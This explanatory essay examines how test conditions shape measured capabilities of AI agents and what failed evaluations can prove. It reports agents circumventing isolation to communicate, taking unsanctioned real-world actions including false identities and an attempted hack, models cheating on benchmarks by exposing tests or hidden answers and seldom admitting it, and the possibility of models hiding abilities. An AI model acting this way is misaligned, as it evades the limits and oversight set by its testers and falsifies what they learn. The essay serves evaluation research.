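Identity checks were the clearest obstacle in 2025. In one RepliBench task, the agent has to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity card that can fool a simple automatic check. Every model failed, and some tried to draw the card from basic shapes. But AISI expected scores to improve substantially, because developers had released better image generators after it ran the test. A finding that models can't pass could therefore soon be out of date if it depends on the quality of current image generators. Any finding that a model can pass would also need to describe the check, since a bank may inspect the images much more closely than a simple program does.

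Human helpers could remove that obstacle altogether. AISI concluded that models would face significant barriers to the ordinary financial system "without human enablers", and someone who lends an agent a bank account is an enabler. The help counts as part of the agent's achievement if the agent finds and persuades that person itself, as GPT-4 did with the TaskRabbit worker, but an account supplied by the tester is one of the test conditions.

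The number of agents matters because more agents make more attempts, and agents that can communicate may also divide up the work or pass on what they learn. Suppose that each of 700 agents has a 1% chance of discovering a trick that solves a task. If they work alone, about seven will solve it. At least one will almost certainly find the trick ($1 - 0.99^{700} \approx 0.999$), so if they can share it, all 700 may solve the task.

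### Agents that change their own conditions

In most tests, the testers set the conditions and expect them to stay the same until the run ends. An agent that is good at acquiring resources will change them. If it writes itself a new tool, it changes its access, $A$. If it hires a person, it changes the human help, $H$. If it earns money and buys more computation, it exceeds the budget the testers intended. A claim about acquiring resources therefore has to specify the starting conditions and what the agent may do to change them. The capabilities that Sharkey and colleagues call reachable depend on both.

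A model's ability to acquire resources also affects how reassuring its other test results are. The invented model that hunts for flags solved 9 tasks when its runs cost \$100 and 14 when they cost up to \$10,000. If the model can earn \$10,000, the higher score is the relevant one, though its developer might rely on the lower score by assuming that a model acting alone would never have that much money.

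In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation changed a test condition that their testers believed was fixed, their isolation from one another. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* reports that the agents exchanged messages and found another way to communicate after researchers removed the first. One of the agents later tried to hack another company's systems.

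The evaluation was meant to measure what isolated agents could do, but the agents shared information. A success is therefore evidence about the group and doesn't show that one agent could have done the same alone. The runs also weren't independent, so the usual way of calculating the chance of at least one success doesn't apply.

The same problem arose at AISI that month, on a smaller scale. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to test what a capable attacker could do with the models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent created several false identities on live services. It also left public messages that offered to collaborate with other agents and explained how to reuse its accounts.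 Later agents found and used them.

The episode shows that one model could open accounts on a live service, outside the simulations that RepliBench relied on. It doesn't give a success rate, because nobody had asked these agents to open accounts. AISI stresses that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions. In some runs, for example, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the exercise had no solution within the rules. AISI also says that it can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

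Testers are sometimes mistaken about the test conditions. In an exercise that the testing company Irregular ran with OpenAI's models, the testers had given their fictional target a name that happened to match a real website. They had also accidentally connected the test environment to the internet, and the model attacked the real site. The testers would have wrongly described the set-up as having no internet access. To report the conditions accurately, testers therefore need to check the records of what an agent reached, as well as the settings they chose.

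### What testers can safely try

After its incident, AISI said that testers would have to justify internet access, which they had previously granted by default in cyber tests. It is also building finer controls on what agents can reach, and monitoring that can block an action during a run. On 1 October 2026, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the remaining work.

These precautions seem right, but they limit what evaluators can learn. A model can show most of its mathematical skill in an isolated test environment. To acquire resources, an agent would need money, computers and people outside that environment, so a safe test has to imitate them. An attacker or an escaped agent would not be limited to imitations, so the conditions that matter most are among the hardest to test.

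Testers also have intermediate options. They could give the agent access to a short list of websites whose owners have agreed to take part, or allow real payments up to a small limit. A person could approve each message before it is sent, although this would slow the agent down and might block the action being tested. Each option would produce somewhat different results, so the claim should specify which one the testers used.

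With these details filled in, "the model can acquire resources" might become the following claim, in which every number is illustrative:

> Model $M$ starts as one agent in a standard scaffold, with a command line, access to 50 live websites, \$500 and no identity documents. Its testers have spent \$20,000 on elicitation, including fine-tuning. It has no filters, almost never refuses, and gets no human help except from people it hires or persuades. In at least 20% of runs, it has \$1,000 or more after 30 days, having paid for all its own computation.

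This claim doesn't cover whether an agent can copy itself or resist shutdown, which need separate claims. A threshold for misuse might assume that a criminal lends the agent a bank account. The right success rate is debatable too. A rate of 20% sounds unreliable for most tasks, but an agent that doubles its money can use the profit to pay for another attempt, so even 1% could be concerning.

A laboratory could test this claim today with 50 simulated websites. If the model failed, the laboratory could accurately report that the model had failed with simulated websites, but would not yet know whether it could succeed with live ones.

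## How much do results change when the test conditions change?

The invented model solved none of the 20 tasks in plain chat and 14 as an agent with a large budget. Results for real models change just as much. In 2026, several organisations each tested a model, changed one condition and retested it with the same weights. Their results give a rough idea of how much each condition matters.

### One model, two harnesses

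ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. A model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. The games don't test dangerous capabilities, but they show the effect of a harness unusually clearly.

In July 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI examined the runs and attributed much of the low score to the harness (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, the text it writes for itself before acting. Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest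 moves.

OpenAI then reran the public games with two settings changed. The harness now kept Sol's reasoning, and it summarised a long history instead of cutting it (OpenAI calls this compaction). Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the games, tested it both ways on a semi-private set. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of "reasoning effort", a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

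| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's context management | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The run that scored 62.7% cost about \$26,000, and the one that scored 99.9% cost about \$19,000. OpenAI announced the 99.9% score at Astra's launch. ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other companies' models, because its standard harness gives them all the same minimal interface. It includes everything needed to solve each game and lets the model choose which notes to keep. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should succeed under those conditions. OpenAI had already argued, when it wrote about Sol, that a harness that discards a model's reasoning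 doesn't resemble ordinary use, because OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in its products.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scores 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness than at maximum effort in the standard one. It also corrects a comparison that many outlets, including The Next Web, had printed between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. But the headline overstates the harness's role, because Astra still scores 62.7% in the standard harness, 54.9 points more than Sol in the same harness. OpenAI's context management adds another 37.2 points.

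It seems wrong to attribute either figure to the model alone, because Astra can't play without a harness, and any harness determines what it remembers from one move to the next. Which figure to use depends on the purpose. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, since nobody has tuned it for one of them. For a danger threshold, the higher figure is relevant, because OpenAI offers these settings to its customers and the better result was also cheaper.

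The table also shows that the effect of one condition depends on the others. OpenAI's context management adds 80.5 points at low effort but only 35.9 at maximum effort. Raising the effort from low to maximum adds 45.2 points in the standard harness but only 0.6 in OpenAI's. A tester who changed one setting at a time from a single starting point could easily conclude that reasoning effort matters enormously or hardly at all, depending on which harness they started with.

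### How reliable success has to be

METR reports a model's ability at software tasks as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs. (This is a later measure than the "horizon" in METR's 2024 protocol, which came from adding up average success rates.) For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR gave 170 tasks to people and to AI agents. It recorded how long the successful people took and how often each agent succeeded, then fitted a curve for each agent. In a simple form, the curve for tasks of length $t$ is

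$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $k$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the probability is one half.

A model's success rate can fall very slowly as tasks get longer, so its time horizon can depend heavily on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's older task suite, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Both figures come from the same model, runs and harness.

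These two points give $k \approx 0.58$, and the curve then gives a horizon for any success rate. The horizon would be about 7 seconds at 99% and about 200 hours at 10%. Neither number is reliable, since both lie well outside the range where METR had good data, but they show that "it can do five-hour tasks" means little without a success rate.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and has nothing to do with reliable performance. He is right about most jobs, since an employer can't use an accountant who gets half the accounts wrong. The bar is also low for a model that has to complete a long chain of steps by itself without anyone noticing a mistake. But it is high for some kinds of misuse, just as opening half the locks he tries would be a high success rate for a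 burglar.

### Runs in which the model cheats

A time horizon also depends on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure one for GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated runs in which the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested in the same kind of harness.

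A tester can count a cheating run as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success. If ten runs of a task include four honest successes, two cheats and four failures, these rules give success rates of 40%, 50% and 60%, respectively. The choice of rule changes the time horizon more when the curve of success rate against task length is flatter. Moving from 40% to 60% multiplies the odds of success by 2.25. If the odds rose by the same factor on tasks of every length, a model with a curve as flat as Claude Opus 4.5's would have a time horizon about four times as long ($2.25^{1/0.58} \approx 4$).

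AISI studied cheating in capture-the-flag tests, defining cheating as a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against the rules. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates AISI published in July, from 475 runs of each model.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
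| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Some models searched the web for the answer, and others got round the sandbox's limits or probed the testing software. When AISI asked them afterwards whether they had cheated, less than half the time they said that what they had done was wrong. Testers therefore can't find these runs just by asking the model.

None of the three scoring rules is right for every dangerous capability. If a model looks up the flag on the web, it hasn't shown that it can break into the practice computer, so counting the run as a success would overstate its hacking skill, but counting it as a failure may understate that skill, because the model might have broken in if it hadn't found the shortcut. If the model reaches the flag by breaking into the testing software, it has shown real hacking skill, though against an unintended target. A tester who only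 needs to know whether the model can attack computers should probably count that run separately and describe what the model did.

METR believes that the prompts in a scaffold, which are part of the elicitation conditions, can also affect how often a model cheats. A tester who rewrites a prompt may therefore change the horizon by changing how many runs need a ruling.

### Larger token budgets

When AISI raised the number of tokens a model could use on each of its shorter cyber tasks, the success rate rose steadily. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more, and some only with 50 million. A tester who stopped every run at 5 million would have recorded these tasks as failures. On two public tests of software engineering, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. The Decoder reports a gain of about 22% on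 difficult academic questions, with budgets of up to 5 million tokens.

In the cyber tests, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. With a budget of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{success rate} \approx a + b \log_2 T,$$

where $b$ is the gain from one doubling. Going from 1 million tokens to 10 million takes about 3.3 doublings, and so does going from 10 million to 100 million. If both steps add the same amount, the second costs ten times as much. (The pattern can't continue for ever, since a success rate stops at 100%.)

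With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about \$10 for an average run and less than \$60 for the most expensive one. A criminal could easily afford that, so a safety test capped at 1 million tokens imposes a limit that few attackers would face. AISI warns that its curves could shift with larger samples. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that AISI also advises reading any finding about a model's cyber risk together with the budget used to test it.

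Testers sometimes choose a low token limit for reasons unrelated to any attacker. AISI caps runs at 2.5 million tokens when it estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, because without the cap the newest models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. AISI acknowledges that the cap and a simple scaffold understate what the models can do, but using them makes its figures comparable across models. In its larger exercises, where a model attacks a whole simulated network, AISI allowed 100 million tokens and found that Claude Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

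So a horizon measured under the cap tracks the trend between models well, but it is a poor estimate of what an attacker could achieve. Someone who reads only the number can't tell which of these it was meant to measure.

### Ten attempts at 10%

An attacker can also spend more by making repeated attempts. With $n$ independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1 - (1-p)^n$, so a 10% chance becomes 65% over ten attempts. Reaching 95% takes 29 attempts, which would cost \$290 at \$10 each, AISI's average cost for a run. If the model succeeded only once in a thousand attempts, reaching 95% would take about 3,000 attempts and \$30,000, which an organised criminal group could still afford.

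The calculation fails if testers apply it to an average over many tasks. If a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts across a set of tasks, different combinations of success rates on the individual tasks can produce that average, and they lead to different results after ten attempts.

| What lies behind the 10% average | Tasks solved at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| A 10% chance on every task | 65% |
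| A 20% chance on half the tasks, none on the rest | 45% |
| Certain success on a tenth of the tasks, none on the rest | 10% |

In the last case, repeating a task achieves nothing. To find out which case they are in, testers have to run each task several times and record the results for each task separately.

Results also depend on how a token budget is divided between attempts. Ten runs of 1 million tokens use as many tokens as one run of 10 million, but if a task takes at least 10 million tokens to finish, every short run will fail. Ten short runs are better for a quick task in which the model often starts with the wrong approach. Evaluators should test both because an attacker could try both.

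Extra attempts add most to the risk of harm when failures have little consequence and success is easy to recognise. Both are true for an attacker looking for flaws in a widely sold program. The attacker can install a copy at home and run a model against it all week without the vendor finding out, and the program crashes when an attempt works. The 65% figure is right for this attacker but too high for someone making a chemical, who may not have the materials for ten attempts.

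METR acknowledges that very few of its tasks punish mistakes and that none involves other autonomous agents. Both points come from METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work, which Witkin, a critic of the time horizon, quotes in *Against the METR graph*.

### Improvements after the test

People also keep improving a model's results after the test is over. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) reviewed methods such as better prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. It measured each gain by the increase in training computation that would have produced the same improvement. Most methods were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures come from individual benchmarks and much older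 models, so they don't show how much a new scaffold would improve Astra's results. But they explain why evaluators began to consider a safety margin, an allowance for enhancements that nobody had made yet. In 2024, METR published a short report on research that could help evaluators decide how large that margin should be.

We can also judge the size of an effect by comparing it with the progress between models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's 20 November 2026 update to its time horizons, adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

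At that rate, several effects of test conditions equal a year or more of progress. Opus 4.5's horizon at 50% success is 10.7 times its horizon at 80%, a difference of 3.4 doublings, or about 12 months. Sol's range, from 11.3 hours to more than 270, is at least 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months. A threshold stated as a time horizon without a success rate or a rule about cheating could therefore take effect a year early or late.

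In November, an outside analyst checked another weak point in the estimates, METR's measure of task length (ErnestScribbler, 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*). METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as its exact length, which ignores the people who failed and the uncertainty of an average over a few attempts. No person completed some of the tasks, so METR had to estimate their length. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about four months of progress.

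The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but doesn't change the doubling time. That is reassuring about the trend, but a capability threshold concerns the length of the horizon, which is less certain. ErnestScribbler also describes a possible bias that he couldn't test and that could change the doubling time. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short.

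Statistical choices can also change the results. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The horizons of earlier models changed less. Recent models solve most of the suite, so few tasks are left to show where their limits lie, and their estimated horizons depend more on the fitting method.

### Changing the tasks

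METR's November update also includes work whose quality a program can't check, and the models did much worse at it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

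OpenAI's records of its own research support the same conclusion. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. Success varied greatly by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data like these to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of tasks AI can handle in real work.

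OpenAI's tasks, scoring and mix of models all differ from METR's, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Even so, a 50% horizon of a working week is hard to reconcile with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day unless the kind of task matters a great deal.

The difference between benchmark tasks and real ones probably matters less for some dangers than for others. Breaking into a computer resembles a benchmark task because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. Planning a long campaign under uncertainty is more like the work that models still do badly. A time horizon measured on software tasks may therefore be a fair guide to a model's ability to break into computers but a misleading guide to its ability to plan a campaign.

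### When extra effort changes little

Better test conditions don't always raise a model's score. The Decoder reports that on one of AISI's simulated network attacks, older models such as GPT-4o stopped making progress early and gained little from more tokens, while progress by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber rose steeply beyond 1 million tokens. Older models tend to get stuck and use the extra tokens repeating themselves.

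METR found something similar when it let six models spend up to \$10,000 per run on speeding up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already improved dozens of times. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimates that people spend about \$2,500 for each 1% speed-up, a quarter of the models' maximum budget per run.

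Changes to the testing software can also have little measurable effect. When METR moved to a new task suite and new infrastructure in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals (METR, 2026). But those intervals can be very wide. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. A change that doubled a model's horizon could go unnoticed within an interval that wide.

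A developer could cite flat results like these as evidence that its elicitation gap is small, but they are good evidence only for the condition that the testers varied. If a model's score is the same at 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens, a budget of 200 million is unlikely to raise it. But results can be flat in one harness and steep in another. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's score barely changed with reasoning effort when it could keep its reasoning, but more than tripled between low and maximum effort when it couldn't. To show that the gap is small, a developer would have to vary the conditions together, at least those that the people in its threat model could change. A flat result for one model also can't be assumed to hold for its successor, since the newer models in AISI's exercise kept improving at budgets where the older ones had stopped.

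## What does a failed test show about conditions that were not tried?

If a model breaks into a practice computer once, without cheating, then at least one set of conditions is enough for it to do so. A failure is evidence that the conditions the testers used are not enough. It is evidence about other conditions only where there is some reason to expect the same result. This difference follows from Harding and Sharadin's definition of ability, which requires only that some set of conditions be enough.

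But the success has to be genuine, and checking that can take work. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have memorized.

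*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites Apollo Research's observation that models often succeed with better elicitation after failing without tools or a scaffold.

### Bad luck and the wrong set-up

A model that could do the task may fail a test through bad luck or because the set-up doesn't bring the capability out. More runs reduce the effect of bad luck but do little to correct for a poor set-up.

Imagine that a model attacks a practice computer 20 times with the same scaffold and budget and never succeeds. If its true success rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of 20 failures is $(1-p)^{20}$. This falls to 5% when

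$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14,$$

so at 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 14%. An attacker with ten attempts at that rate would succeed 78% of the time. Twenty failures are therefore weak evidence of safety even in the set-up tested. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 runs without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. At \$10 a run, the average cost in AISI's cyber tests, that is about \$3,000 and \$30,000.

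Similar runs provide less information than independent ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) recommends a standard correction: divide the number of runs by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of runs in each group of similar ones and $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. If the 20 runs are four prompts run five times each, and $\rho$ is 0.5, they are worth only about seven independent runs. As a rough guide, the upper bound then rises from 14% to about 36%.

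The doubt about the set-up needs a different calculation. Let $\pi$ be the chance, before the test, that the model has the capability under some condition in the stated set. Let $s$ be the chance that the test would reveal a real capability. If a model without the capability never passes, then after a failure

$$P(\text{capable} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)}.$$

| Chance before the test | After failing a test that reveals 60% of real capabilities | After failing one that reveals 95% |
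|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 15% | 2% |
| 60% | 38% | 7% |

If the chance that the model is capable starts at 30%, a failure on the weaker test only halves it. Repeating that test hardly helps if the scaffold is the problem. For example, if further runs could raise $s$ from 60% to at most 65%, the chance after a failure would still be 13%.

Testers rarely know $s$, but they can estimate it. Kaur recommends trying the procedure on a positive control, a model already known to have the capability. Kaur adds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. Older models that testers first judged incapable and later found capable would make useful controls too.

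A few controls give only a rough estimate of $s$. If a procedure reveals the capability in 6 of 10 controls, the 95% interval for $s$ runs from about 26% to 88%. If the new model had a 30% chance of having the capability before the test, a failure could lower that chance to anywhere between 5% and 24%. The controls may also be easier to elicit than the new model, especially if the new model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

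The starting chance, $\pi$, is a judgement that testers can base on how earlier models did. Perplexity might help them set it, because it doesn't depend on a scaffold. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts GPT-4's log-perplexity on the company's own code at about 0.91, and associates major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics with values below 0.8. A model at 0.75 should therefore start with a higher $\pi$ than one at 0.9, even if both fail the same test. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning in steps raises a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity, so high perplexity doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability either.

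### What a claim of absence assumes

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, break down the reasoning behind "it failed, so it is safe". Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. They argue that the conclusion needs at least three assumptions about the model being tested:

1. **Coverage of threats.** The evaluators have considered every route by which the model could cause the harm.
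2. **Valid proxy tasks.** A model that fails the proxy task can't do the dangerous task, so success on the proxy must be necessary for the harm.
3. **Adequate elicitation.** The evaluators have brought out the model's full capabilities.

If the proxy task is opening a bank account, the second assumption fails for an agent that can support itself with cryptocurrency, because it doesn't need an account. Each assumption can fail separately, so moderate doubts about all three add up. If the evaluators are 90% sure that they have covered the relevant route, 90% sure that the proxy is valid and 95% sure of their elicitation, and these doubts are independent, they will catch a dangerous model only 77% of the time. If they initially put the chance that the model is dangerous at 30%, a failed test lowers it to 9%, compared with 2% if elicitation were the only doubt.

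Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumptions for misuse, because evaluators only have to find what malicious actors could find. Evaluators can also have better access than those actors. For example, they can be given a model without safety training and allowed to fine-tune it, while the public gets a monitored service. It would still be hard for evaluators to match what a hostile government could find.

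For a model acting alone, they see no current way to justify the assumptions. The model might notice a route no person has thought of, or do the dangerous task without the skills that the proxy tests. Evaluators would also have to get close to the "true limit" of its capabilities. That requirement seems too strict if the threshold concerns a particular deployment, where the model can only do what is possible with the resources it has or could obtain. But it's hard for evaluators to list everything a very capable model could obtain.

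A claim about the *next* model needs more evidence than a failed test of the current one. Developers often look for precursor capabilities, skills they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and plan to stop when they see them. This works only if enough training computation separates the precursor from the dangerous capability. A developer who tests after each doubling of training computation could miss the warning if the dangerous capability appears with only 50% more computation than the precursor. Barnett and Thiergart say no method exists to predict the size of this gap, or even whether there is one.

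They conclude that regulation should require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, and should stop development if the justification is inadequate. For high-risk systems, they want the assumptions to hold with "very high probability". If they are right about autonomous models, that rule would stop much current work, even where tests found no dangerous capability. A regulator who finds this too severe could still require developers to publish their assumptions, so that outsiders could see which one a negative result depends on most.

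### The evidential ceiling

Kaur asks how much a clean result, one with no harmful outputs, can prove on a fixed budget. The "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between two hypotheses, that the risk is elevated or that it is acceptable. Kaur's main example compares a harm rate of $p$ with one half as large. After $n$ independent prompts and no harmful output, the odds of the higher rate change by a factor of

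$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful output and $p$ is 1%, the factor is about 0.07, so the odds of the higher rate against the lower one fall by a factor of about 14. If $p$ is 0.1%, the factor is 0.77, and the result is hardly any evidence against the higher rate. The table shows how many prompts without a harmful output are needed to reduce the odds by a given amount.

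| Higher harm rate | To halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur checked has 2,100 items, enough for everything in the top row but only for a halving in the second. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't even halve the odds when the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur says nobody has shown that weapons risks are more common than that, but doesn't claim that any particular one is that rare.

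One of Kaur's results only seems to contradict the asymmetry between success and failure, because it concerns how often a model does harm, not whether it can. At a harm rate of 1%, finding no harmful outputs in 520 prompts is stronger evidence than finding one. We would expect about five harmful outputs at that rate and between two and three at the lower rate it is compared with, so finding only one favours the lower rate.

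Kaur also finds that a reproduced harmful output can change the odds that a model is capable at all far more than a clean result does. If a testing procedure has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a reproduced harmful output multiplies those odds by 100. A clean result barely changes them if even a capable model would rarely produce the harm.

The ceiling depends on the testing procedure as well as the number of prompts. If an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If it succeeds against 90% of both, its failure provides no evidence. Kaur warns that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each after reading the last reply, has run only one trial.

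The weakest premise is probably that the test prompts represent the ones that matter. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Kaur accepts that finding no harm with prompts from one source puts no upper limit on harm from another source unless something links the two. An attacker doesn't draw prompts at random from either source. The formula therefore accounts well for the chance of missing a harm within one set-up, but it reveals little about a new scaffold unless the testers can estimate how often their whole procedure would reveal the capability. Kaur also says that the boundary would change if adaptive testing were shown to find rare harms with fewer trials than the theory allows.

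### Can a model hide what it notices?

The calculations so far have assumed that the model does its best. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) drops that assumption. Its theory treats the model and its evaluator as agents that each divide possible inputs into groups (a "partition") and can't tell apart inputs in the same group. Its one axiom is that an input affects an agent's reply only through the group it falls in.

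An evaluator shows a model two programs, one of which has a security flaw, and asks whether each is flawed. A model that can't tell them apart must give the same answer for both, so it gets one wrong. A model that can tell them apart may deliberately do the same. The evaluator can't distinguish the two models from their answers alone.

Mahran generalises this example. A model that draws every distinction its evaluator draws can reproduce the behaviour of any agent that sees only what the evaluator sees. Passing a suitable test therefore shows that the model draws at least certain distinctions. Failing does not show that it lacks one unless the model is "cooperative", meaning that it passes whenever the distinctions it draws make passing possible.

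A harder test has the same problem. Mahran defines an "echo test", in which the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply the evaluator can't distinguish from that input. No test that this evaluator can mark reveals more than the echo test about which distinctions the model draws. So a safety case that infers inability from behaviour alone has to assume that the model is cooperating.

The proof has several limits:

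- It shows that a suitable set of false answers exists, not that the model could work them out. A real model may imitate a weaker one badly. Even then, evaluators can't recognise the imitation unless they know what an honestly weak model's mistakes look like.
- It covers a model with fixed weights and no memory between questions. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can reveal what tests of the unchanged model can't.
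- It concerns distinctions, which are necessary for a skill but not sufficient. A program that simply copies its input passes the echo test and can't do anything dangerous. The test therefore says very little about whether a model can hack.
- It assumes that the evaluator relies on behaviour the model controls. A log that the model can't alter limits what it can hide.

The theory also gives no estimate of how likely a model is to be uncooperative, which is what a decision-maker most needs to know. Experiments with models that hide their abilities provide some evidence about this. If there is a 10% chance that a capable model would hide its ability successfully, a test that would otherwise reveal 95% of real capabilities reveals about 86%. The chance that a model has the capability despite failing the test then rises from 2% to 6%. That is a serious difference, but the failed test is still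 some evidence that the model lacks the capability.

### Ways to reduce the doubt

Developers can act before a score reaches the threshold, which gives them a safety margin. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a way to work out how large it should be. They place dangers on a single scale and take the highest level at which any test succeeds as the result. This is a lower bound, because tests can miss real capabilities. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that the result falls at least $d$ levels below the truth is

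$$e^{-kd},$$

where $k$ measures the tests' sensitivity. With $k = 0.92$, the tests have a 60% chance of giving a result within one level of the truth, and a 95% chance of one within 3.3 levels. A developer who wants a 95% chance of catching a model that has just reached the threshold must therefore act on results 3.3 levels below it. The price is false alarms. A model that is really two levels below the threshold would trigger the same response about 70% of the time.

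This calculation requires a single scale of danger and a known sensitivity, but in practice the elicitation gap varies with the starting point. For the invented hacking model, a margin of five tasks would have covered the gap when starting from the agent, but less than half of the gap when starting from the command line.

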